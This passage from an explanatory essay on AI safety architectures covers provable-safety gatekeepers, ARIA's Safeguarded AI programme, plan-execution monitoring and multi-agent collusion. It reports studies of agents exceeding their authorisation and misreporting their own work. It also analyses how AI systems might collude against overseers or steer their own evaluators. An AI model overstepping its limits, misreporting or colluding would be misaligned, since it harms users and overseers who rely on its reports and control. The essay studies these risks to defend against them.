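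The result also depends on what happens if the two sides can't agree. Turan, Collins and colleagues (2023), whose co-authors include Dalrymple, describe code that uses a "random dictator" as the fallback, where a random draw decides which side's favourite policy wins. In the hospital, the wards would pick the first policy and the clinics the third, so on average the wards would gain 4 and the clinics 3. Each policy's gains add up to 7, so no lottery can give both sides more than that. The second policy gives exactly those gains, so it wins without a lottery. This choice of fallback, a technical detail that few of the staff would notice, gives the wards an extra half point.

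Stakeholders can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the wards falsely claim that the third policy is worth nothing to them, the solver picks the second policy for certain, and the wards gain 4 instead of 3.5. A side can't gain by doubling all its scores, because this doubles every product and leaves the solver's choice unchanged. The elicitors would have to detect false claims about preferences, which are harder to check than a copying time.

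### Doubts about the design

People evaluate formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple raised this objection himself and asked why the design shouldn't rely directly on informal judgement. He answered that informal judgement is inconsistent too, both between people and within one person, and that societies have reduced harm by writing laws with increasingly precise limits. He also pointed out that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code, and that this code is highly reliable.

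The comparison with Google helps only partly, because Google also learns from running its code. Users notice when something breaks, whereas a specification meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be right the first time. The objection matters less for the hospital, because its specification might be a few pages long and a rehearsal on a copy of the database would reveal some of the gaps.

Another objection is that a proof about a model doesn't carry over to the real world. Dalrymple once made this criticism of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also wants AI with provable properties, but now thinks people can make good enough models, probably with credal sets. Commenters under Kolly and Segerie's post were less hopeful. One with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Another asked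 whether the model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in every computer.

A third commenter replied that the model could treat any action as risky if it can't rule out that the action exploits such a flaw. Training would then favour simple actions that are easy to verify. This seems right, but a policy that avoids every action the model treats as risky may be able to do very little. One reviewer found it quite implausible that anyone could use this approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which he considered a minimum for being useful.

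The search for a policy may itself be dangerous. A commenter objected that finding such a policy essentially means building and aligning a general AI, and that whatever finds it will be optimising against the theorem. Dalrymple accepts that the search needs a very capable AI system, but argues that the system can only propose policies inside the formal model. The checker tests the whole network, so it doesn't matter whether a bad policy comes from a misunderstood goal or from deception. On the separate worry that the AI systems might collude, he relies largely on Drexler's arguments.

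I think the search for a policy that satisfies the theorem remains a serious problem. Managers who choose the best-looking of many plans tend to pick one they have overrated, and the search likewise tends to pick policies that look good because of errors in the model. Suppose one policy in 100,000 scores well only because of something the model leaves out. A search through a million policies will find about ten of these, and all ten can have valid proofs. A wider credal set reduces the number, but only for the kinds of error the engineers thought to include.

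Dalrymple describes the architecture as a compromise for a time when AI may arrive before anyone knows how to build a system that humanity could defer to permanently. He doesn't claim that it solves the whole problem of aligning AI.

### Safeguarded AI

In 2024, Dalrymple got the chance to develop these ideas as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) replaces the long list of parts with a simpler arrangement called a gatekeeper. Some AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, others search for proofs, and training produces a controller that is easy to verify. A small, formally verified program then accepts or rejects the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024)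 describes a family of approaches that share three core components: a world model, a specification and a verifier.

The 2024 thesis contrasts proof with testing. Passing a limited set of test questions gives little confidence about how a model will handle the questions nobody tried. A proof would cover every set of starting conditions that the engineers allow.

The thesis also gives an example specification, under which an AI controller is acceptable if there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody comes to harm who would have been safe if the controller had done nothing. Suppose that in 100,000 simulated weekends, the migration harms a patient in 40, but in 32 of these the old server would have failed and harmed the same patient. Only the other eight weekends count, so the hospital's controller passes. The specification ignores any patients the migration saves, so it limits harm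 but doesn't measure whether the migration is worthwhile.

Dalrymple organised the programme around three claims that he wanted to refute.

| Claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications |
| A provably safe system couldn't compete | A controller that has proven limits and, in simulation, outperforms uncertified ones |
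| Nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in production |

Success might also have helped AI developers reach an agreement. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that the main developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven limits. The approach would have to make it safe to release superhuman agents fully in less than 15 years, and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Developers could still be giving up as much as 95% of that value for over a decade. Turan and colleagues had already warned that some laboratories might find the cost too high and take a riskier path.

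The programme started with theory and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on tooling lists 22 theory projects, which aim to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. In April 2025, nine teams were starting on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Of the two Oxford teams, one wanted to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to help balance the power grid, and the other planned to check AI systems that run business processes.

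### Why the programme changed

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have succeeded.

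ARIA later dropped the next round of applications to physical systems such as power grids and chose cybersecurity instead. Its stated reason, on the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, was that progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. The gatekeeper was meant to provide safer access to powerful AI, which matters less if anyone can use powerful AI without one. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser.

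In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May, Ammann (2026) moves the £18 million to tooling. Ammann says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The tools should let large numbers of AI agents write software, hardware designs and scientific models that come with proofs. The programme will end in late 2027.

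The original programme aimed to prove that an AI agent would act safely in the world, while the new one concentrates on proving that the things AI agents make are correct. This narrower goal avoids much of the difficulty with world models, because engineers can describe a computer far more completely than a power grid or a hospital ward. People's role hasn't changed much, though. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people need to audit carefully.

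She also leaves open how much the AI agents can help. The approach doesn't require anyone to trust them blindly, but that still depends on how reliable and aligned they are. The programme is watching whether it can assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Results so far

ARIA has published more plans than results. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with companies. The original programme's main goal was a controller running in the real world with a proven safety limit, and I found no announcement of one.

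A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post, apparently Kolly or Segerie himself, said he didn't recommend such designs to policymakers mainly because of the lack of prototypes. The post had suggested testing the idea on a Super Mario game, and he thought somebody should have done this by then if it were truly simple. A commenter who had studied the underlying mathematics couldn't work out what the test would involve. ARIA later asked for prototypes in simple environments such as Atari games.

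The best evidence that AI systems can write useful proofs comes from outside ARIA. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of proof about the protocol's logic and 5.3 million more to show that the compiled program follows it. The work took four weeks, whereas expert teams usually need years, according to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026).

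The division of labour was close to Dalrymple's. People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents then wrote the proofs and flagged 1% of the code for people to check. To test the method, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both faulty versions insecure.

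Encryption is a favourable case, because cryptographers have spent decades working out what a secure messaging protocol must guarantee. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. ARIA is now funding similar work, offering each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security software with machine-checked proofs, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice from September 2026. A separate team will then try to break into the software.

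Ammann's list of possible applications includes the integration of health records, so the hospital's project isn't far-fetched. A single hospital probably couldn't justify the cost, but a supplier that moves records for hundreds of hospitals might. The supplier could prove that its migration script copies every listed field unchanged and never deletes a record before comparing it. The hospital's managers would then not need to judge those parts of the plan.

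The managers would still need to check that the list of fields includes the free-text notes, and a nurse who knows where allergies are recorded would review that list better than a mathematician. The proof also wouldn't cover how doctors behave on the night of the move, so the managers would have to judge that part of the plan themselves.

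## How is an approved plan kept within bounds while it is carried out?

The managers' signature on a plan doesn't stop the executor from doing something else. In many agents, the plan is just text that a model reads before it starts an ordinary ReAct loop. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models this way on four benchmarks. They counted a run as faithful if the agent did every declared step in order, even with extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the benchmark. For plans of more than ten steps, like the hospital's, the rate was below 12% in ten of the twelve combinations, although few plans were that long. Long plans probably do worse partly because small chances of straying add up over many steps, as forecasting errors do.

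Oota and colleagues also tried executors whose software enforced the structure of the plan. Success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks in a simulated home and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The best design for the household tasks carried out several plans and kept the most promising result. The hospital can't do that on a live database, so it should expect a smaller gain.

### How often agents go beyond their instructions

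An executor can also do things that the plan never mentioned. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In one task, the agent may read a forum to find out why a program won't compile, but may not post from the user's account. Four recent models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same in the runs where they finished the task. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

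In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%). A fixed plan helps mainly against the malicious instructions. These rates don't predict how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks came from known failures and the test environment didn't block the forbidden actions.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them and gone beyond the stated scope in 10%. In about 90% of the episodes, the harm was lost effort and trust rather than irreversible damage. The study could count only problems that developers noticed and complained about.

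Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Limits that don't depend on the executor

Telling an agent what it may do helps keep it within bounds. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder, with and without a statement of what the user had agreed to. Removing the statement raised one model's rate of unauthorised actions from 0% to 17.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 3.9% to 15.8%. For the first model, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios.

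Written limits don't always work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, ran 900 tests that continued real coding sessions. Most of the overreach was mild. When a written instruction explicitly banned an action, two of the three models didn't take it, but the third sometimes did. The hospital therefore needs limits that other software enforces, whatever the executor tries to do.

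| Bound | Limit for the executor that copies clinic records | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three hours per clinic | Its database login expires |
| Money | £2,000 for extra storage | A prepaid account with no overdraft |
| Permissions | Read the old clinic records and write to the new system | The databases' own access rules |
| Permitted tools | Copy and report | A small program that rejects any other request |
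| Reversible steps first | No deletion before a full comparison and a signature | The login that allows deletion doesn't exist until the managers sign |

The executor can ask for more time or money but can't grant itself either. Del Rosario and colleagues distinguish between the tools an agent needs for its current step and the kinds of action its role ever allows. At the hospital, the copying role would exclude deletion even if a faulty step required it.

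Qu and colleagues found that the rate of unauthorised actions varied widely with the program that runs the model and passes on its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took such actions in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which the researchers ran without its permission checks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the environment deliberately blocked nothing, the rate ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7% across programs. This suggests that the limits around a model can matter more than the choice of program.

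Limits on an executor should cover what it reads, which is easy to forget. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts the consequences a user might want to control into spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. One agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests had to find a target figure in its workspace, but it searched other folders and read a private finance file. The hospital should let the copying executor read only the clinic tables.

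Even perfect enforcement leaves room for harm, because an executor with permission to write to the new system can write the wrong dose there.

### The trial run and the point of no return

The hospital can schedule the reversible steps first, starting with a trial run at one small clinic. The executor copies 500 records and separate software compares them with the originals, while the doctors keep using the old system. If the comparison fails, the engineers delete the new copies, and patients are unaffected.

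Before each later clinic moves, the engineers create a rollback point, a saved state they can return to. It is useful only if somebody has tested the return. If restoring the old system takes six hours and the clinics must open at hour 48, the managers have to decide by hour 42 whether to roll back, even if the copying is going well.

The managers kept the old database for a month, but this doesn't make the whole move reversible. Once doctors enter new prescriptions only in the new system, going back to the old one would lose those prescriptions. The hospital can postpone this point of no return by having the new system also send every entry to the old one, which costs more but gives the managers a few days of real use before they commit.

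The managers' signature matters most at such a step. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use an agent for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was emailing a professor (4.65 out of 5). They felt this less strongly about a higher-stakes task whose result they could check. Several regretted that the agent had acted without showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success.

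### Checking that the rest of the plan still works

A plan that was valid when the managers signed it can become invalid during the night. Execution monitoring, a technique from classical planning, can detect this. Before each step, software checks that the conditions needed for all the remaining steps still hold, except those that the remaining steps will create themselves.

The software works out these conditions backwards from the goal. If *a*ᵢ is step *i*, and pre and add mean the same as for the plan validator, the set of facts that must hold before step *i* is

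*R*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*R*ᵢ₊₁ \ add(*a*ᵢ)),

and after the last step, the set is simply the goal. So before step *i*, the hospital needs whatever that step requires, plus everything that later steps require and step *i* won't supply.

Suppose step two saves a backup of the old database, step five copies the second clinic's records, and step ten, which needs the backup, switches the doctors to the new system. If a technician overwrites the backup on the first night, a check of step five's conditions will still pass, because copying doesn't need the backup. The monitor also checks the conditions of later steps, so it stops the work at step five instead of letting the hospital discover the loss at step ten.

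The same calculation can save work. If an engineer has already compared a clinic's records by hand, the conditions for the next step hold, and the executor can skip the comparison. Researchers in California used this method in the early 1970s for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms.

Like a plan validator, a monitor can't check a condition that nobody wrote down. It also needs accurate information about the hospital's systems, and this shouldn't come from the executor, because agents can misreport their own work. Tang and colleagues found such misreporting in 23% of the episodes they studied, for example when an agent claimed success too early.

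### When to replan

Replanning should start when a comparison fails, a condition is broken, or the work is forecast to pass hour 42 or exceed its budget. New information can also be a reason to replan, such as a nurse's report that some allergies are in the notes field. An executor that thinks it has found a better method can suggest it, but should continue with the approved plan in the meantime.

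Agents don't seem to need to reconsider the plan after every step. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared agents that planned one tool call at a time with agents that planned everything first and replanned only when a tool call failed. On questions that required looking up facts in databases and documents, the two were about equally accurate, but the agents that planned ahead used two to three times fewer tokens. The result may not hold for a migration, because a failed call was usually one that returned no valid result. A copy that loses 600 allergy fields still returns a result, so it would not cause the agent to replan.

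Frequent replanning can also make the work worse. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that web agents with fixed plans gave more consistent results than a single agent that could change its plan. The replanning agent often repeated actions in a loop, lost track of its progress or marked parts of the task as finished too early. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You et al., 2026) found that, in simulated robots, replanning could be so slow that agents missed their deadlines even when they completed their tasks. A controller that decided when to replan and limited the tokens for each attempt cut tokens per attempt by 62% to 92% and reduced the share of missed deadlines from 85.5–100% to 4.7–50%.

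Developers can also train an agent to choose when to plan. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) treats a new plan as justified if the old one is finished or something unexpected has happened, such as a new threat in a game. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average reward from 0.343 to 0.387, while its token use fell from about 1,870 to 1,714. The training rewarded results in the game, so these results don't show that the agent would ask for approval when a new plan needed it.

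### Which changes need fresh approval

The managers shouldn't have to approve every change. Retrying a failed copy or swapping two similar clinics affects nothing they relied on when they signed. A revision should need their approval if it changes the goal or a bound, weakens a check, moves the point of no return, or adds a step that spends money, sends information outside the hospital, deletes something or opens private data. They can approve some responses in advance, such as "if more than 40 records fail, restore the clinic and stop".

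Rules like these can still fail if software compares each revision only with the one before it, for example when the proposers may replace one step at a time without asking.

| Revision | Reason | New step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparisons are running late | Compare one record in ten |
| 2 | The network is slow at night | Copy two clinics together |
| 3 | The new server is short of space | Skip the second backup |
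| 4 | The old server is overloaded | Move finished clinics to an archive file |
| 5 | The archive disk is full | Delete the archives of clinics that passed |

Each change is a reasonable response to a real problem. After the fifth, though, the hospital is deleting the old copies of records after comparing only a tenth of them with the new ones. The managers had rejected the cheapest plan because it deleted the old database before the comparison, and the hospital is now carrying out a similar plan that nobody approved.

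Each revision shares eleven of its twelve steps with the previous one, so the distance between them, as defined earlier, is 1 − 11/13 ≈ 0.15. A rule that allows any distance below 0.2 from the previous plan would accept all five revisions. But the final plan shares only seven steps with the signed one, a distance of 1 − 7/17 ≈ 0.59.

The software should therefore compare every revision with the last plan that people signed. Under the same rule, the second revision would already need approval, because its distance from the signed plan is 0.29. The distance measure counts all steps equally, so the software should also rerun the plan validator, with conditions such as "the old database stays in place for a month" included in its definitions. The managers could drift in the same way by approving a series of small changes, so each request should show them the difference from the original plan.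 None of the tests of overstepping measured this kind of drift. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave each run only five minutes.

### How often to stop and check

The monitor can run quick checks before every step, such as whether a database is online. A full checkpoint, in which staff compare records and investigate any differences, takes more work, so the hospital has to decide how often to hold one.

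Suppose each check costs *c* and the checks are *T* hours apart. Errors arrive at a rate of *r* per hour, and each does damage *d* per hour until a check finds it. An error is equally likely to occur at any time between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 hours on average. The expected cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *r* · *d* · *T*/2.

Longer intervals make the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *r* · *d*/2, is zero, which gives

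*T* = √(2*c*/(*r* · *d*)).

With *c* = £200, *r* = 0.02 and *d* = £5,000, the best interval is √(400/100) = 2 hours. The checks and the errors then cost £100 an hour each, for a total of £9,600 over the 48 hours. Checking every hour or every four hours would cost £250 an hour in total, only a quarter more, so rough estimates are good enough.

The error rate is the hardest number to estimate. A rate of 0.02 per hour means one error in 50 hours on average. Even if the true rate were five times as high, a three-hour trial run would be error-free 74% of the time, so records of migrations at other hospitals would be better evidence.

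The formula also assumes that every check finds every error. If a check finds an error only half the time, the average error lasts 1.5*T* instead of *T*/2, and the best interval falls to about 70 minutes. Errors also don't arrive at a steady rate. They are probably more common just after doctors start using the new system and after replanning, when the executor is carrying out steps that nobody has rehearsed. The hospital should check more often at those times.

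The formula fails when harm is irreversible, because it assumes that damage stops once somebody finds the error. A check one hour after the old database is deleted can't bring back the records. The hospital needs a check immediately before such a step, whatever the usual interval. If there is a 2% chance that the new copy has a serious fault, and deleting the old one would in that case cost £2 million, a check that finds half of these faults saves £20,000 on average and costs £200. If no check can show beforehand that the step is safe, the hospital should postpone it until the new system has been in use long enough for faults to appear.

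## Could the whole pipeline behave like a single agent?

Logins, budgets and rollback points limit one executor at a time, so they don't determine how the proposers, evaluators and executors behave together. Drexler thinks the combination is safe too, and writes in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that in his architecture "neither the parts nor the whole amount to 'a superintelligent AI'".

A chess program gives a reason for doubt. One part lists the legal moves, another scores the positions they lead to, and a third plays the move with the highest score. None of the parts has the aim of winning, and an engineer could run them on three separate computers, but the program as a whole still plays to win. An open agency has a similar structure. If the proposers write a set of plans *P*, the evaluators and managers give each plan *p* a score *S*(*p*), and the executors carry out the best one, then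 the pipeline as a whole carries out

*p*\* = the plan in *P* with the highest *S*(*p*).

The pipeline as a whole still optimises, whoever or whatever fills its roles. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, cites MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games, as evidence that separating world-modelling, planning and action need not make a system less capable. But MuZero is also an example of separate steps working together as one very strong player.

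### How much selection does the pipeline apply?

Engineers can measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the options. Keeping the best of *n* plans applies log₂ *n* bits, which is 2 bits for the hospital's four plans and about 10 bits for 1,000. Because plans are selected by their scores, the process favours plans that look good as well as plans that are good.

Ten bits is not much selection. An employer who picks one of 1,000 applicants applies about as many, and few people would call the recruitment process an agent. But selection adds up over a sequence of choices. If the proposers offer four versions of each of the twelve steps and the managers always pick the best, they apply 24 bits. If a plan's score is the sum of its steps' scores, this is equivalent to choosing the best of 4¹², or about 17 million, whole plans. Approving the migration ward by ward helps the managers understand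 it, but it also lets them select more strongly if they see several alternatives for each ward.

Selection alone stops when the task ends. Four further features would make the pipeline more like an agent.

Goals can persist between tasks even when each task has a deadline. Suppose a supplier uses the same pipeline to move records for hundreds of hospitals, and the pipeline's evaluators always prefer plans that need fewer staff. Each migration ends after 48 hours, but together the migrations push hospitals toward using fewer staff for years.

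Shared memory lets the system use one task to prepare for another. If the proposers can read a store of old plans and criticisms, a note saved while planning the first hospital can change the plans they write for the fiftieth.

The pipeline may also influence its own evaluators. A plan might include a sensible-looking step that replaces a slow critic with a faster one, or it might have a proposer write the inventory the critics rely on. Either step would affect how later plans are scored, so a proposer could get higher scores by changing the critics or what they rely on.

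Finally, a developer may train the proposers on the plans that managers accepted. Suppose 1% of plans include a three-year support contract with the developer, and managers accept these plans twice as often because the contract looks reassuring. If the developer retrains the proposers to imitate accepted plans, the odds of such a contract double in each round. After ten rounds they have risen from 1:99 to about 10:1, so about 91% of plans include one. The pipeline has then acquired a tendency that nobody chose, even though managers approved every plan used in the retraining.

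### Positions that no member holds

A group can also reach a decision that all its members oppose. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how this happens when members vote on connected questions. Suppose the hospital may delete the old database only if three conditions hold, and three evaluators judge each condition.

| | The copy is accurate | No other system needs the old database | Doctors can work in the new system | Delete? |
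|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, because each rejects one condition and therefore rejects the deletion. But each of the three conditions has majority support, so the group accepts all the conditions while rejecting the deletion that follows from them. If the software holds a vote on each condition and then applies the rule, it deletes the database even though every evaluator opposed that. If it holds a vote only on the deletion, it keeps the database, but its records contradict one another.

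List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all members alike and all questions alike. To be consistent, a group therefore sometimes has to adopt a position that most of its members reject. In *Group Agency*, they argue that a group that reliably stays consistent in this way can be an agent in its own right, even though it consists only of its members and the way they are organised.

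The hospital can avoid this error by letting any single objection stop an irreversible step. But List and Pettit's account could still apply to the pipeline as a whole. They describe an agent as, roughly, a system that represents its surroundings, has aims, and acts to bring the surroundings into line with those aims. The pipeline arguably does this for as long as the migration lasts, through its inventory, specification and executors. The hospital is an agent in this sense too, without causing alarm. A pipeline becomes dangerous when it has aims that people didn't set and can't change.

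### Drexler's case against collusion

In the discussion so far, no part of the pipeline has tried to deceive anyone. Collusion is a separate danger, in which the AI systems coordinate against the people who separated them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejected the familiar argument that very capable systems would inevitably collude, so critics could never keep proposers honest. He repeated his case in 2022 and 2025. He says that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

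Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that disrupt it. The last column applies them to the hospital.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | The hospital's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Seven, with four proposers and three critics |
| Works even if some refuse | Fails if anyone refuses | One honest critic is enough, if managers read every objection |
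| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Depends on whether one model fills every role |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Critics receive the plans and little else |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | One migration, unless a supplier reuses the pipeline |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Participants lack this knowledge | The instructions need not mention the other roles |

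Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose the second column. Varied proposers give better options, varied critics find more errors, and a fixed model that handles each task separately gives more stable results.

A small calculation shows why the number of participants matters. Suppose a deception works only if every system joins. A system that joins gains *G* if it works and loses *L* if somebody exposes it, while a system that stays out gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that all the others join, joining pays only when

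*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the loss is three times the gain, *p* has to exceed 75%. Suppose each system thinks that each of the others has an independent 95% chance of joining. In a group of six, the chance that the other five all join is 77%, so colluding is worth the risk. In a group of seven, the chance falls to 74%, which is too low.

Opposed aims raise the bar further. If a system that exposes the deception earns a reward of *R*, the condition becomes

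*p* > (*R* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*).

If the reward is half as large as the gain from colluding, *p* has to exceed 87.5%, and colluding is worthwhile only in groups of up to three. If the reward is at least as large as the gain, colluding is never worthwhile.

### Would smarter systems find a way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of superhuman AI, thinks such arrangements would fail against much smarter systems. If 20 of them could all do better by cooperating, they would look for a way to do so, perhaps one that no human designer had considered. He suggests that each could simulate the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seem likely to do the same. People couldn't take part, because they can't predict the AI systems nearly as well. If people could predict an AI that well, he argues, they could negotiate with just one and wouldn't need 20.

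The dispute is about the 95% figure in the calculation. Among 20 systems, with no reward for exposure, colluding is worthwhile if each system is at least 98.5% sure of each of the others. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to reach that confidence by modelling one another's reasoning. Drexler expects them to realise that the others have different training, knowledge and aims, and that colluding would be risky. Arithmetic can't settle this, because the answer depends on how well one AI system can predict another that it has never met.

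Another commenter argued that systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with people. The reply was that only almost exactly opposed goals would prevent the systems from cooperating with each other. For example, people might switch off two systems that each value being switched off at 0 and having full control at 1. The two do better by removing the people and tossing a coin for control, which is worth 0.5 to each. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can train models with exactly opposite goals.

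His other objection concerns the critics. A system that looks for deception in other AI systems has to be good at reasoning about deception, an ability he would rather keep out of AI. He would prefer a system confined to one engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts thinking about minds, although he expects that to fail too. The objection identifies a drawback of Drexler's design, because a critic that can explain how a proposer might hide a flaw in a migration script could also hide one itself.

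Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. But his claim gives the hospital little help, because its managers need to know whether their own arrangement prevents collusion. A commenter objected on similar grounds that copies of one model seem quite likely to collude and that nobody knows how to prevent it.

Drexler largely accepted the point about copies. He would treat several copies as a single source of information, limit their communication and deny them a shared clock so they can't coordinate the timing of their actions. He would also restart offline copies from a saved state and question them many times in different ways, which makes a consistent deception harder to keep up. These measures are useful, but they are in tension with his claim that one model can fill every role, because seven copies of one model protect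 against collusion much less than seven independent participants would.

Dalrymple finds Drexler's argument convincing for large groups of carefully designed systems. But for an unconstrained game between two systems, such as a debate, he agrees with Yudkowsky that the chance of collusion probably approaches 1 as the systems become superintelligent. If he is right, a hospital that uses one very capable proposer and one equally capable critic has a much weaker safeguard than it seems to have.

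Dalrymple's own architecture relies less on critics. It has a large group of estimators report on the state of the world, partly so that a few of them can't mislead the rest of the system. The AI systems that help the verified simulator can change only how fast it works, and he thinks this leaves them almost no way to coordinate or gain power.

### What separately run models have done

Recent evidence bears on two of Drexler's conditions, similarity and communication. Models can already match one another's choices without exchanging anything. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, models asked for a metaphor about time mention a river so often that two independent runs would both do so about 65% of the time. The same tendency could help two copies settle on a signal without either proposing it to the other. The judges that Goel and colleagues tested in 2025 favoured models that resembled them,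 which helps a similar proposer much as a deliberate agreement would. Neither study gave the models a reason to deceive anyone, so neither shows collusion.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Limits on communication therefore protect a pipeline only while somebody checks that they work. The incident is weaker evidence against Drexler's other conditions, because many of these agents shared an aim, unlike a proposer and a critic who gains by exposing it.

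### Where does the power come from?

Some critics think that dividing a system into parts only makes its dangerous ability harder to locate. Under Dalrymple's post, a commenter warned that such designs risk "playing shell games with the generator of large effects on the world", though no more than similar proposals do. In a shell game, the ball is always under a different shell from the one you are looking at, and the comparison comes from the essay *Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022).

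tsvibt illustrates this with an imaginary inventor defending a perpetual motion machine. Whenever the questioner asks what lifts the weights, the inventor points to another part of the wheel. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but the work never gets done anywhere. A proposal for safe AI can fail in the same way if it always argues that this or that part is too weak to do harm, while claiming that the whole can transform the world. Strong wholes can certainly have weak parts, as a brain has neurons. But people can't infer from the weakness of the parts that the whole is safe, because somewhere the system works out how to have large effects, and they need to understand what directs it there.

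Drexler's critics also put this as a dilemma: either none of the separate services is capable enough to matter, or one is so capable that it brings back the whole problem of aligning a powerful AI. Drexler answered that his argument about collusion doesn't assume weak parts, so the proposers may be superintelligent. He is therefore open about which part may be powerful, but his answer makes the system's safety depend on the structure around the proposers.

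Dalrymple replied that he expects the modelling stage mostly to consolidate science that people already understand. In his view, the large effects come from engineering, which happens during the search for a policy, and the specification and the checker direct that search. The commenter suspected that the risky new understanding would arise earlier, while the AI systems were building the world model. Dalrymple thinks they would discover little at that stage, because existing data leave most open questions in physics undecided.

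tsvibt suggests asking any such proposal where its smarter-than-human work takes place, what determines its direction, and how much it relies on human judgement. The hospital can answer these questions at the start. The proposers do the difficult work, the specification directs it, and the managers judge the result. After several rounds of training on accepted plans, the second answer is no longer complete, because the record of past approvals also directs the proposers. A proposal that can't answer may still be sound. In a building, different beams may carry the load depending on where people put the furniture.

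### Telling a unified pipeline from an organised one

The hospital's supplier could look for differences in behaviour, since it can't read the aims of a pipeline from its diagram.

| What the supplier does | An organised pipeline | A unified pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Compares plans for many unrelated tasks | Side effects vary with the task | The same unrequested side effect keeps appearing |
| Refuses a step | The plan changes or the work stops | Another part brings about the same result by a different route |
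| Replaces one proposer with a model from another developer | Its habits disappear | The other parts steer the new plans back towards the old pattern |
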